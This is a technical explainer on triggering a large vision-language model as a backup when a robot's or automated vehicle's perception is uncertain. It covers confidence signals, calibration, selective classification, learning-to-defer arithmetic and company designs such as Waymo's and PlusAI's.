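# Using a large foundation model as a backup when a robot's or vehicle's perception is uncertain

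## What the arrangement is and what it is meant to fix

Robots and automated vehicles recognise their surroundings with fast neural networks trained for that one job. These networks handle ordinary scenes well but can fail on unusual ones. One proposed remedy is to add a second, much larger model and call it only when the fast network's output suggests that it may be wrong. The larger model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text. Its training is far broader than the fast network's, but it takes longer to answer, so it serves only as a backup.

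An experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the parts of the arrangement work together. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car drove along about 110 metres of road at a target speed of 6 metres per second. The route contained seven vehicles, which the car's detector had learned to recognise, and four objects unfamiliar to the detector: two traffic cones, a street barrier and a trash can.

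The detector and the planner on board form the *primary stack*, the fast, specialised system that runs all the time. When the trash can comes into view, the detector draws a box around it but gives its label a low confidence score. Any score below 0.8 raises an "unknown-object" warning. This warning is the first part of the *trigger*, the rule that decides when to call the large model. For the second part, the system runs its planner on several plausible versions of the scene. It calls the model only if knowing which version is correct should improve the car's path enough to justify the call, and the reply should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

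The *backup model* runs on a cloud server. In this experiment it is a chain of three models. A larger detector names the object, a segmentation model outlines the lanes and obstacles, and a VLM chooses whether to keep the lane, move left or move right. Software turns that choice into a path and sends it to the car. Under an *override rule*, this path replaces the one the planner was following if it arrives in time, matches the car's current position and stays on drivable road. Otherwise the planner keeps its own path. In both cases the planner still computes steering and throttle twenty times a second and enforces its collision limits, so the cloud never steers the car directly.

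An unrecognised object can leave a cautious machine slow or stuck, as well as cause a collision. Without the cloud, the car stayed far from every unknown object and took 25.94 seconds on average over ten runs, compared with 22.35 seconds with the triggered backup. A car that called the cloud every five seconds, regardless of the detector's output, took 24.09 seconds and made four calls, while the triggered car made two. Chen and colleagues also tested a crossroads where the unknown objects were a doghouse and a moving Cybertruck. The car without the cloud failed near the turn every time, because its planner left so much room around unknown objects that no workable path remained.

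### Confidence, and two ways of judging it

A typical classifier scores each class on a fixed list and reports the one with the highest score. That score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is called the classifier's *confidence*, but it is not guaranteed to match the probability that the reported class is correct.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated detector, 80 percent of the labels scored at 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A perfect score is zero.

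*Sensitivity of confidence* is a different property. It is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests VLMs on questions about driving scenes, reports both calibration and AUROC. Both are useful because a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. A detector that gives every label a confidence of 0.9 and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and it is useless as a trigger because no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. A detector that scores all its right answers at 0.99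 and all its wrong ones at 0.98 is far too confident in its errors, yet a threshold of 0.985 catches every one. A trigger first needs scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration matters once somebody wants to set the threshold by reasoning about probabilities.

An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the data on which engineers trained or tested the primary stack, as the trash can was. A *confident mistake* is an error that the primary stack makes with high confidence, so the trigger never fires. The two can occur together, but a network can also be confidently wrong about an ordinary pedestrian or give a strange object a suitably low score.

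### Why a broadly trained model might do better

The most obvious reason a detector fails on rare inputs is that it can only assign labels from a fixed list. Chen and colleagues trained the onboard detector on 38 classes of object. It can give an object outside those classes a wrong label, give it a label with a low score, or miss it altogether.

Engineers do lengthen the list and collect more examples, but improvement can be slow. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) write for Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, that learning systems in the real world often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal gains, a much slower improvement than classical theory predicts. Ganguli, who heads research and development at PlusAI, a maker of software for driverless trucks, writes in *How SuperDrive's Vision-Language Model Tackles the Unexpected*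 that a narrowly trained model would have to see endless combinations of construction zones, accidents, weather and human gestures.

A *foundation model*, such as a VLM, is a large model trained on broad data that can attempt tasks nobody specifically trained it for. The hope is that its internet-scale training images, video and text included trash cans, burning cars and people waving traffic past an accident, even if no driving dataset contains them. Ganguli's examples are cones laid across a lane, which imply a detour, and a worker whose wave gives a driver right of way. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post by the robotaxi operator Waymo, describes a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a system that measures only free space would not detect a reason to stop. The VLM can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around or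 take another route.

These are good illustrations but weak evidence, because both come from companies describing their own products and neither company gives a success rate for its examples. The trash-can experiment does not provide the missing evidence either. Its cloud detector recognised the unfamiliar objects because Chen and colleagues had trained it on all 49 object classes in their dataset, including the 11 they withheld from the car. Their result supports the claim that a correct answer, delivered in time, improves the driving. The whole design also depends on whether broad pretraining produces correct answers on inputs that a specialised network cannot handle, which has to be tested separately.

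Another way to address rare failures needs no second model running while the vehicle drives. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a method that separates finding a system's failures from fixing them, and that includes an in-house agent called Meteor. A developer who finds rare failures quickly enough can correct them through training before the next release. A runtime backup is meant for the failures not yet found.

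### From refusing an answer to passing it on

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than deep learning. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace it to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition. Chow's reasoning takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that the classifier's best answer is right. Suppose a wrong answer costs E and a refusal costs R. Answering then costs (1 − p) × E on average, and refusing costs R for certain, so refusing is cheaper whenever

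p < 1 − R/E.

If a wrong answer is twenty times as bad as a refusal, the classifier should decline to answer whenever its confidence is below 0.95. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that under the best possible rule, the error rate can be calculated from how often the system refuses at each threshold.

The weak point is p, because the rule requires a good estimate of the probability of each class, as the lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* point out. This is the calibration problem again. R is a problem too, because the cost of a refusal is often hard to state. For this reason, according to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set explicit costs aside. They studied the trade-off between *risk*, the error rate on the inputs a system answers, and *coverage*,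 the share of inputs it answers. This approach is called selective classification.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied selective classification, in which a model can decline to answer, to modern image recognition. Its method takes a trained network and a risk level chosen by the user, then finds a rejection rule that meets that level with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed an error of 2 percent with 99.9 percent probability, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five. To meet that guarantee, the network answered almost 60 percent of the images and declined the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv's later SelectiveNet trains the rejection rule and the classifier together, and the user chooses in advance what share of the images it should answer.

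Leaving 40 percent of inputs unanswered may be tolerable for a photo archive, but a truck at motorway speed has to respond to every object in its lane, so something else must handle the inputs its model declines. The lecture slides already mention two options, another system or a human supervisor, and the second is still used today as remote assistance for driverless cars. If a backup model handles the declined inputs, their share becomes the *query rate*, the fraction of inputs or decisions that the backup has to handle, and 40 percent would be too high for a backup.

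Engineers call this kind of chain a classifier cascade. A model that needs little computation processes every input and classifies the easy ones, and only the rest go to a model that needs more. The aim is usually to save computation. The simplest version uses only the first model's confidence to decide which inputs to pass on.

*Learning to defer* adds a consideration that Chow's rule lacks, namely how good the second decision-maker is on the same input. The arithmetic changes accordingly. Let q be the probability that the backup answers correctly, and let C be the cost of calling it in delay, computing and communication. Calling costs C + (1 − q) × E, which beats answering alone whenever

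q − p > C/E.

Suppose C/E is 0.05. If the detector has a 0.6 chance of being right about the trash can and the VLM has a 0.9 chance, the gain is 0.3, far above C/E, so the call is worth making. If the same object is in thick fog and both models have a 0.6 chance, the detector's confidence is just as low but the gain is zero. A trigger based only on the primary stack's confidence gives the same result in both cases. In learning to defer, developers train the handover rule on data about both the primary system and the backup so that it can distinguish such cases.

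On a road, some errors matter more than others, but the sum weights them all equally. Mislabelling a trash can on the far pavement, for example, does no harm. Chen and colleagues therefore added their second check, on whether the answer would change the car's path.

### Called on demand, always running, or driving alone

A large model can also run continuously beside the fast system, without a trigger. This is the *always-on design*, and the systems that companies have described publicly resemble it much more than they resemble the trash-can experiment.

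Waymo's December 2025 post describes two components that feed a third. The *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to identify objects and their properties quickly. The *driving VLM* uses camera data to handle scenes that are complicated to interpret. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on Waymo's own driving data. The third component, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the vehicle's trajectory, which a separate validation layer then checks. The full-size models are too big for the vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour (distillation).

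In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explained the division of labour more bluntly. VLMs are good at high-level reasoning and supply "hints", but the company found them "too slow for real-time control" and lacking in spatial awareness on their own. Neither post describes an uncertainty trigger, such as a confidence score, a threshold, or any other condition under which the VLM starts to run.

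PlusAI's design has three layers. *Reflex*, a fast end-to-end model, handles everyday driving. *Reasoning*, the VLM, looks at camera images once or twice a second and suggests a plan, such as slowing down or shifting lanes, but has no access to the controls. *Guardrails* checks what Reflex proposes to do in response. Ganguli argues that the slow rate is acceptable because the trucks can see up to a kilometre ahead, which often leaves tens of seconds. This account doesn't include an uncertainty trigger either. Ganguli writes that Reasoning steps in when a scene looks unfamiliar, but he describes the VLM as "always watching" for such scenes, not as waiting for Reflex to report a low score.

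In KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*, an interview from around mid-2024, a reporter asked when the Chinese carmaker's VLM, which it calls System 2, gets triggered. Lang Xianpeng, the vice president in charge, replied, "Systems 1 and 2 always work." The VLM ran three or four times a second and the fast model, System 1, more than ten. KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self-driving tech* gives the fast system 95 percent of routine driving and the slow one the complex or unknown 5 percent. On Lang's account, that split can only describe where the slow model's advice matters, not how often it is queried. Li Auto has since presented a successor, MindVLA, which Gabriella (2025), in *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA*, describes as one driving model that integrates end-to-end learning with VLMs.

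According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the company similarly leaves safety-critical control to its fast system, while a slow model runs at a low rate and gives the planner structured guidance about the scene. The recent commercial product that comes closest to having a trigger is Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) says the model writes out its reasoning "only when needed", which saves computation in routine driving. But it is a single network that sometimes reasons at length before it produces a trajectory, not a primary stack that hands doubtful inputs to a separate model.

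None of these companies has publicly confirmed that it calls a large model when its perception system has low confidence, though some may do so without disclosing it. The evidence for the triggered design therefore comes from research systems, and the companies' mileage on public roads is not by itself evidence for it.

The third option is to let one large model do everything, from camera images to trajectory. Waymo built a research prototype like this, EMMA, on top of Gemini. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that EMMA handled complicated scenes much better than a traditional modular system, but had poor spatial reasoning and high computing costs. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called such designs "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Tesla and the British company Wayve are betting that simple architectures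 will win once they are large enough. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in its argument, because the standards it recommends favour a company with its head start. The Understanding AI article suggests that the gap between the two approaches may be smaller than either camp admits, and points out that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

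The main advantage of a trigger over the always-on design is that the model can be far larger, because a model called only a few times per trip can run on a server. An always-on model has to fit the vehicle's computer, which is why Waymo and PlusAI distil theirs into smaller models and why Li Auto's had 2.2 billion parameters.

The drawback is that the backup then depends entirely on the primary stack's score. When the fast system is confidently wrong, a triggered VLM never receives the image, whereas an always-on VLM would still process it. On the validation data that Chen and colleagues used to choose the threshold, their detector flagged 71 percent of unfamiliar objects. On test data with six other unfamiliar classes, it flagged 61 percent, so the backup could not help with nearly four in ten unfamiliar objects.

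## Choosing the signal that calls the backup model

The warning in the trash-can experiment came from the detector's own label scores. Designers can also get a signal by comparing several networks or sensors, measuring how far an image is from the training data, or checking how much the planned movements vary. Most of these methods take extra computing time on every frame, including the great majority where nothing is wrong.

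### The network's own scores

The cheapest signal is the top *softmax* probability. A classifier first gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The trigger fires when the largest p falls below a threshold. The network computes these numbers anyway, so the signal is free.

Its main weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 4 and 4 give a top probability of 0.987, and so do logits of 1, −4 and −4. An object that matches every known class poorly can therefore still get a high confidence if it matches one of them better than the rest. Two common alternatives also depend on the absolute size of the logits. *MaxLogit* uses the largest raw score, and *energy* combines all of them through log Σ exp(zⱼ). Another score, *entropy*, measures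 how evenly the probability is spread across the classes.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested MaxLogit, energy and entropy on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of city driving. They measured how well each score distinguished ordinary Cityscapes images from images with debris on the road, artificially inserted objects, artificial fog or artificial rain. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. They attribute the low values to small anomalies, which barely change the logits.

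This AUROC measures how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A network may label most of a foggy street correctly, in which case high confidence is appropriate even though the image is unfamiliar. Still, a backup is meant for cases like lost cargo on the road, and on those images the three scores reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60.

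Some robots have no such score. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. π₀, one of the best-known VLAs, generates movements by *flow matching*, in which a network gradually turns random noise into an action. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) points out that this process gives no probability for each step, so there is no top probability to compare with a threshold.

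### Disagreement between models

An engineer can train several networks for the same task, with different random starts or data orders, and run all of them on each input. The networks tend to agree where the training data determined the answer. Elsewhere they extrapolate differently, so their answers vary. An *ensemble* of five such networks needs about five times the computing of one. *Dropout* produces a similar spread of answers from a single network by running it repeatedly with a random part switched off each time, which saves memory but still takes several passes.

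Disagreement between models mainly reflects *epistemic* uncertainty, which more training data would reduce. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise and ambiguity in the input, so it remains however much data the network has learned from. According to *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), scores based only on the spread of one model's answers mostly measure aleatoric uncertainty. A backup can help mainly with epistemic uncertainty and can add little when the image itself is poor, as with the object in thick fog.

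In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested separate and merged alarms on a simulated robot arm, adding noise to its sensor readings and changing the system's physical properties. One alarm flagged unusual readings, and the other responded to errors in five small networks' predictions of the next reading. When each alarm triggered its own remedy (cleaner readings for noise, gentler movements for changed physics), the arm completed 80.4 percent of its tasks under combined disturbances. It completed 59.4 percent when either alarm triggered both remedies, and 44.6 percent with no remedies. When only the physics changed, letting either alarm trigger both remedies worked worse than using none. The 80.4 percent figure is somewhat optimistic because the simulator produced the cleaner readings by measuring the same instant five more times, which a real robot can't do.

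The second experiment by Kumar and colleagues is closer to calling a backup model. They used the two scores to decide when to run a larger detector while tracking people in video. Compared with always running the largest detector, this reduced average computation by 58.2 percent and kept detection quality within 0.4 percent.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) report the best figures in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, using a method that requires an ensemble. They fine-tuned two copies of a flow-matching robot model on the same data in different orders. At each step from noise to action, they measured the squared difference between the directions the two copies predicted, and gave later steps more weight. They measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing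 gives 50 percent. Over three test settings, the disagreement score reached 72 percent, 8 points above the best competing method.

On a real robot arm, the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each action computation, increasing the time by roughly half, and gave 73 percent. Four copies added 251 milliseconds and gave 78 percent. The fastest version added random noise to the first copy's weights instead of using a second copy. It took 29 milliseconds and reached 68 percent. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a similar method, making small structured changes to one model's weights. These delays are tolerable for an arm that stacks bowls. A car's detector has much less time per frame, but it is also a much smaller network, so copying it adds less delay.

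### Disagreement between sensors and between frames

Many vehicles carry both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the lidar detects a solid shape where the camera network reports empty road, at least one of them is wrong, even if the camera network's confidence is high. Comparing the two takes little computation, but engineers have to align the sensors in space and time, and a small misalignment causes false alarms. The comparison misses errors that affect both sensors, such as those heavy fog can cause. It also gives little information about what an object is, because lidar can confirm that something is in the lane without showing whether it is a rock or a crumpled bag.

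A label that flickers between successive frames also suggests an error, because a real object doesn't change from cyclist to signpost and back within half a second. *GEM-4D* (2026), which derives a robot arm's movements from generated video, uses a similar signal. Its tracker follows an object from frame to frame and distinguishes a gradual drift in confidence from a sudden collapse. The system calls a heavy VLM to locate the object again only when the loss is serious enough.

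A robot's plans can be compared in the same way, because each new plan overlaps in time with the last one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes STAC, a detector that does this without an ensemble. On the real arm, however, Römer and colleagues found that STAC and another method, based on the spread of one model's actions, scored close to guessing, 14 to 25 points below even their disagreement score that needed the least compute. Checking consistency over time also misses persistent errors, such as a network labeling a trash can as a pedestrian in every frame.

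### Distance from familiar data

An *embedding-distance monitor* uses only the image, not the primary stack's answer. A large pre-trained vision network converts the image into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and similar images get similar lists. To build their monitors, Keser and colleagues passed all the Cityscapes training images through the network and fitted a statistical model to the resulting embeddings. They then scored each new image by how typical its embedding was of the training images' embeddings.

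Their simplest score is the cosine of the angle between the new embedding f and the average training embedding f̄:

c = (f · f̄) / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

This takes one comparison per image, but it treats the training data as a single cluster. A *normalizing flow* can follow a more complicated shape. It learns a reversible function g that maps the training embeddings onto a standard bell-shaped distribution N, and then computes the density of a new one as

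p(f) = N(g(f)) × |det J(f)|,

where J, the matrix of derivatives of g, corrects for the stretching that g does on the way. An image with low density counts as unfamiliar.

With Grounding DINO, a vision network trained on images paired with text, the flow reached an AUROC of 0.95 on real road debris and 0.99 on the inserted objects. The cosine score on the same embeddings reached only 0.82 and 0.61, so a good vision network isn't enough without a good model of the distribution. Keser and colleagues set the threshold so that 5 percent of familiar images would raise a false alarm. At that setting, the monitor missed 16 percent of the debris images and 2 percent of the inserted objects. It caught all of the thick artificial fog and artificial rain, but missed 36 percent of the light fog and 35 percent of the real rain. The artificial rain imitated drops on the lens, and Keser and colleagues suspect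 that the method responds more to changes in the whole picture than to changes in the scene.

The monitor has to run a sizeable vision network on every frame it checks. A larger problem is that an unfamiliar image does not always lead to an error. Keser and colleagues ran Cityscapes-trained networks on images of Indian roads, then kept only the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. With one of these networks, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, rose from 43.6 to 49.4 percent. That is a modest improvement for discarding three-quarters of the images, so many of the errors must have been in images that the monitor rated familiar.

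Robot arms show the opposite problem, with monitors raising alarms during runs that succeed. In tests by Römer and colleagues, two monitors based on unfamiliar observations raised no alarm in only 58 and 54 percent of successful runs, compared with 81 percent for ensemble disagreement. Often, the robot coped with a strange object on the table but the monitor still raised an alarm. In a triggered design, each of these alarms calls the backup model unnecessarily. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) uses the degree of unfamiliarity to choose the robot's response. The robot acts at once in a familiar scene, reasons first in a partly unfamiliar one, and declines to act when the scene is too far from anything it has learned.

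### Spread among planned movements

A planner usually generates several possible paths, and its uncertainty about them can trigger a call to the backup model. Like the second check in the trash-can experiment, this trigger avoids calls about objects that would not change the path.

Qian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *FASIONAD++*, built a driving system on this principle. A fast network plans several trajectories, and a reward model rates each for safety, comfort, efficiency and economy. The system treats the reward r as uncertain and describes it with a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak with heavy tails:

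p(r) = (1 / 2b) × exp(−|r − μ| / b)

Here μ is the expected reward and b is the width of the distribution. If the expected reward is above a threshold and the uncertainty is low, the car follows the fast plan. Otherwise, the system calls a VLM, which describes the situation and recommends a manoeuvre. The fast planner then revises its trajectory. The system can therefore call the VLM when the reward model predicts a low reward with little uncertainty, as well as when the uncertainty is high.

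On nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, the trigger kept most of the VLM's benefit with far fewer calls. The system called the VLM for 8.74 percent of inputs, compared with 23.08 percent for a version in which the VLM ran asynchronously. Both had a collision rate of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for the fast planner alone. The average distance from the human driver's path was 0.69 metres with the trigger, 0.66 with the asynchronous version and 0.74 with the fast planner alone.

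It is less clear whether the system called the backup model at the right moments, because Qian and colleagues did not compare it with random calls at the same 8.74 percent rate. The nuScenes test also only compares plans with recordings, so a bad plan never puts the car in a worse position. When the system drove in a simulator, it scored 64.83 out of 100 against 64.31 for the best rival, but that comparison did not include the fast planner on its own.

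For robot arms, the usual method is to generate several short sequences of movements from the same image and compare them. *VLA-ATTC* (2026) draws two sequences with different random seeds and measures the distance between them after aligning them in time, so that the same movement at a different speed counts as similar. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the model generates more candidates and a small critic network picks one by comparing them in pairs. The method doesn't use a second large model, but its trigger would work equally well for calling one. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) draws K sequences and averages their standard deviation over the next few steps. A high average triggers a closer look at part of the image. The threshold depends on how well the spread predicts the *benefit* of that closer look, which suits a backup trigger better than a prediction of error.

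Repeated sampling takes less computing than an ensemble because the model processes the image only once. It still adds some, and *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) lists the need for repeated sampling as a drawback of existing methods. The spread among samples is also an imperfect sign of error. If a robot can pass a box equally well on the left or right, its samples will split between the two routes although neither is wrong. If perception missed the box entirely, all the samples may agree on a path straight through it.

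### Why good calibration is not enough

A designer with several candidate networks may be tempted to choose the most accurate one, or the best calibrated. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, gives the clearest measurements of why neither is a safe guide. Bailo, an independent researcher, had small, fast decision models play the video game Doom from a text description of the game. Twice a second, a model picks a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item or opening a door. For the offline test, a rule-based program supplied the correct answers to 600 such questions. Five of the models, none of them trained on the game, had nearly equal accuracy:

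| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Clef-Flash 9B | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

The two most accurate models had the least informative confidence, and the best calibrated model, Clef-Flash, ranked in the middle for informativeness. Bailo then passed each model's least confident 30 percent of decisions to Qwen3.6, a large reasoning model that was right 69 percent of the time on its own. For the base version of Laya, this raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.75, 0.15 more than passing on a random 30 percent. The gain over random was 0.05 for the other Laya and zero for Kev and Strands. Across nine models tested with two orderings of the answer options, the rank correlation between AUROC and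 this gain was 0.87.

A little arithmetic explains the pattern. Let a be the fast model's accuracy on everything, k its accuracy on the decisions it keeps, and d the share it passes on. If the backup is equally good on any input, the gain over random choice is

(1 − d) × (k − a).

With a = 0.56 and d = 0.3, a perfect trigger would send only errors to the backup, so k would be 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8 and the gain would be 0.17. The formula doesn't include calibration. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can fully correct their calibration, but the same 30 percent of decisions still go to the backup.

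Bailo chose the best model and the 30 percent rate using the same questions on which he measured the gain. When he made those choices on half of the games and measured on the other half, the gain over random was 0.13, or 0.08 with the answer options shuffled. The combination did not reliably beat the reasoning model alone, but it reached similar accuracy with about a third of the calls. A model trained on the game was already right 86 percent of the time and did not improve when it passed decisions to a weaker reasoner, as the q − p rule for deferral predicts.

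Laya's AUROC was high because its confidence was high on fights and doors, which it handled well, and low on exits and items, which it handled badly. Within any one kind of situation, the AUROC was 0.52, practically chance. If a vehicle showed the same pattern, its designer could replace the confidence score with a fixed list of situations in which to call the backup and lose very little.

The offline test put no time limit on the reasoner. Bailo also played 33 games in real time, calling the reasoner when the fast model was unsure or had stopped making progress. No version reached the level's exit. With all the triggers active, the reasoner's plans covered 83 map squares and opened 8.0 doors per game. A fixed rule that ordered "explore" whenever the same triggers fired also covered 83 squares and opened 9.7 doors, but the player died 2.7 times per game, compared with 1.3 under the reasoner's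 plans. Most of the benefit in exploring the map therefore came from interrupting the fast model and sticking to a new plan, whatever the plan was. In 17 of 25 cases where a closed door stopped the player, the reasoner wrongly concluded that the door needed a key, when the route ran through ordinary doors.

Results from a game like this apply only partly to vehicles. The link between AUROC and the value of deferral is mostly arithmetic and should hold for any classifier. The sizes of the gains depend on Doom, on the use of text descriptions instead of camera images, and on an answer key that never counts exploring as correct. The real-time result comes from three games per version, too few to establish a difference in deaths. Still, it suggests a test that developers of vehicle systems could easily run. They could use the same trigger to call a fixed response, such as "slow down", and check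 whether the large model does any better.

### Confident mistakes

Several features of neural networks make confident mistakes likely. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to divide all of its probability among them, and the list has no "none of these" class unless the designer adds one. Training adds to the problem because the standard loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, keeps falling as p rises, even after the network has every training example right. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99, so the optimiser keeps widening the gaps between logits.

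A network's architecture can also make it confident on unfamiliar inputs. Many networks are piecewise linear, so as an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, each logit eventually changes linearly with the distance t. The gap between the two largest logits then generally grows in proportion to t, and the top probability approaches 1 as exp(−ct) shrinks, where c is a positive constant. Pixel values are bounded, so camera images can't be infinitely far from the training data, but nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall as images become less like that data.

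Mistakes on familiar-looking inputs can instead come from a misleading pattern in the training images. If most pedestrians in those images stood upright, a network may learn to treat upright posture as part of being a pedestrian and label a person crouching beside a car as luggage with full confidence. The members of an ensemble may well make the same mistake, because they all learned from the same images.

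A model's confidence can quickly become less useful for predicting errors when conditions change. Just shuffling the answer options in the Doom questions lowered the base Laya's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.72. Römer and colleagues tested a robot model on ten long tasks, only three of which were in its initial training data. The rank correlation between uncertainty and failure was 0.71 for ensemble disagreement but only 0.10 for the entropy of the model's own language output. They also cite work from 2019 onwards on generative models that remain overconfident. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) warn in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that overconfident judgements from a VLM, the kind of model used as the backup, can make a robot perform worse.

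Some other signals catch some of the errors that confidence misses. An embedding monitor can flag a strange object that the detector has confidently mislabelled, provided the object changes the image enough. It is little help with the crouching pedestrian on an ordinary street. Lidar can show that an apparent person is a flat picture on the back of a van. Signs that a robot has stopped making progress, such as staying still for five seconds or repeating one command, work regardless of confidence. Bailo used four such signs in Doom. These signs suit a delivery robot stuck at a kerb, but they come too late for a car about to hit something.

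Developers can also train a small network to predict errors directly. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a robot model's internal activity to predict how far the model's next action will be from an expert's. The predicted distance should be small when the robot acts correctly, even on a strange input, and large when a familiar-looking input causes a mistake.

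In *AEGIS*, a stronger model temporarily takes control when a similar probe detects rising risk in a weak robot model. The weak model failed in 646 of 700 simulated runs, and the handover rescued 65 of those failures, or 10.1 percent. Handovers at random moments rescued 5.1 percent, so using the probe to time the handover roughly doubled the rescue rate. However, the stronger model was in control for 38 percent of all steps, which is high for a backup. Probes that learn from failures also need recorded examples. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* argues that these are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect, and may not include the failures that occur under new conditions.

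Since the signals miss different errors, a designer might call the backup whenever any of them fires. This catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. If two independent signals each misfire on 5 percent of ordinary frames, at least one will misfire on 9.75 percent of them. For a camera taking ten frames a second, that is almost one needless call every second.

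## Setting the threshold and deciding whose answer wins

A designer who uses a confidence score or another signal to trigger the backup model has to choose the value at which it fires. The designer also has to decide what the system does when the backup model and the primary stack disagree. These choices depend on each other because the benefit of calling the backup model depends on how the system uses its answer.

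### When a call is worth making

In an invented example, a primary stack labels 1,000 objects and gets 50 wrong. The trigger sends 100 objects to the backup model, including 30 of the errors, and the system always accepts the backup's label. The 20 errors that the trigger missed remain. If the backup is right on 80 of the 100 objects, it adds 20 errors, so the total falls from 50 to 40. If it is right on only 70, it adds 30, and the 100 calls leave the total at 50.

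More generally, let s be the number of objects sent, r the number of those that the primary stack got wrong, and b the backup's accuracy on them. The system swaps r errors for s × (1 − b), so the total falls only if

b > 1 − r/s.

The right-hand side is the primary stack's accuracy on the objects sent, 70 percent here, not its 95 percent accuracy on all 1,000 objects. A backup that is right 80 percent of the time can therefore improve a stack that is right 95 percent of the time, as long as the trigger finds the inputs on which the stack does badly. If the trigger picked 100 objects at random, the stack would get only about 5 wrong, and the backup would have to get more than 95 right to help.

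The same arithmetic shows when to stop loosening the threshold. Suppose a looser setting sends the backup another 100 objects, including 10 of the remaining errors, and the backup is right on 85 of them. There are now 45 errors, with 20 from the first hundred objects, 15 from the second and 10 on objects never sent to it. That is still better than having no backup, but worse than the 40 errors under the stricter setting. A designer therefore has to check the gain from each additional batch, because the average gain over all calls can be positive even when the latest batch adds errors.

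So far every error has counted the same and calls have been free. To drop both assumptions, let H₁(x) be the expected harm if the system acts on input x alone, H₂(x) the expected harm if it consults the backup first, and C the cost of the call. H₂ includes the harm from any mistakes the backup introduces. If each call affects only its own input, the total cost is lowest when the system calls the backup exactly where

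H₁(x) − H₂(x) > C.

When every error carries the same loss E, this becomes the earlier condition q − p > C/E. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is optimal for a chain of two classifiers. It also shows that, under mild conditions, a cap on the query rate has the same effect as a fixed penalty on each query. A developer who can send only 5 percent of objects should send those with the highest expected gain. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) derives the same condition for a system that buys outside advice before an expert answers. The advice is worth buying exactly when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

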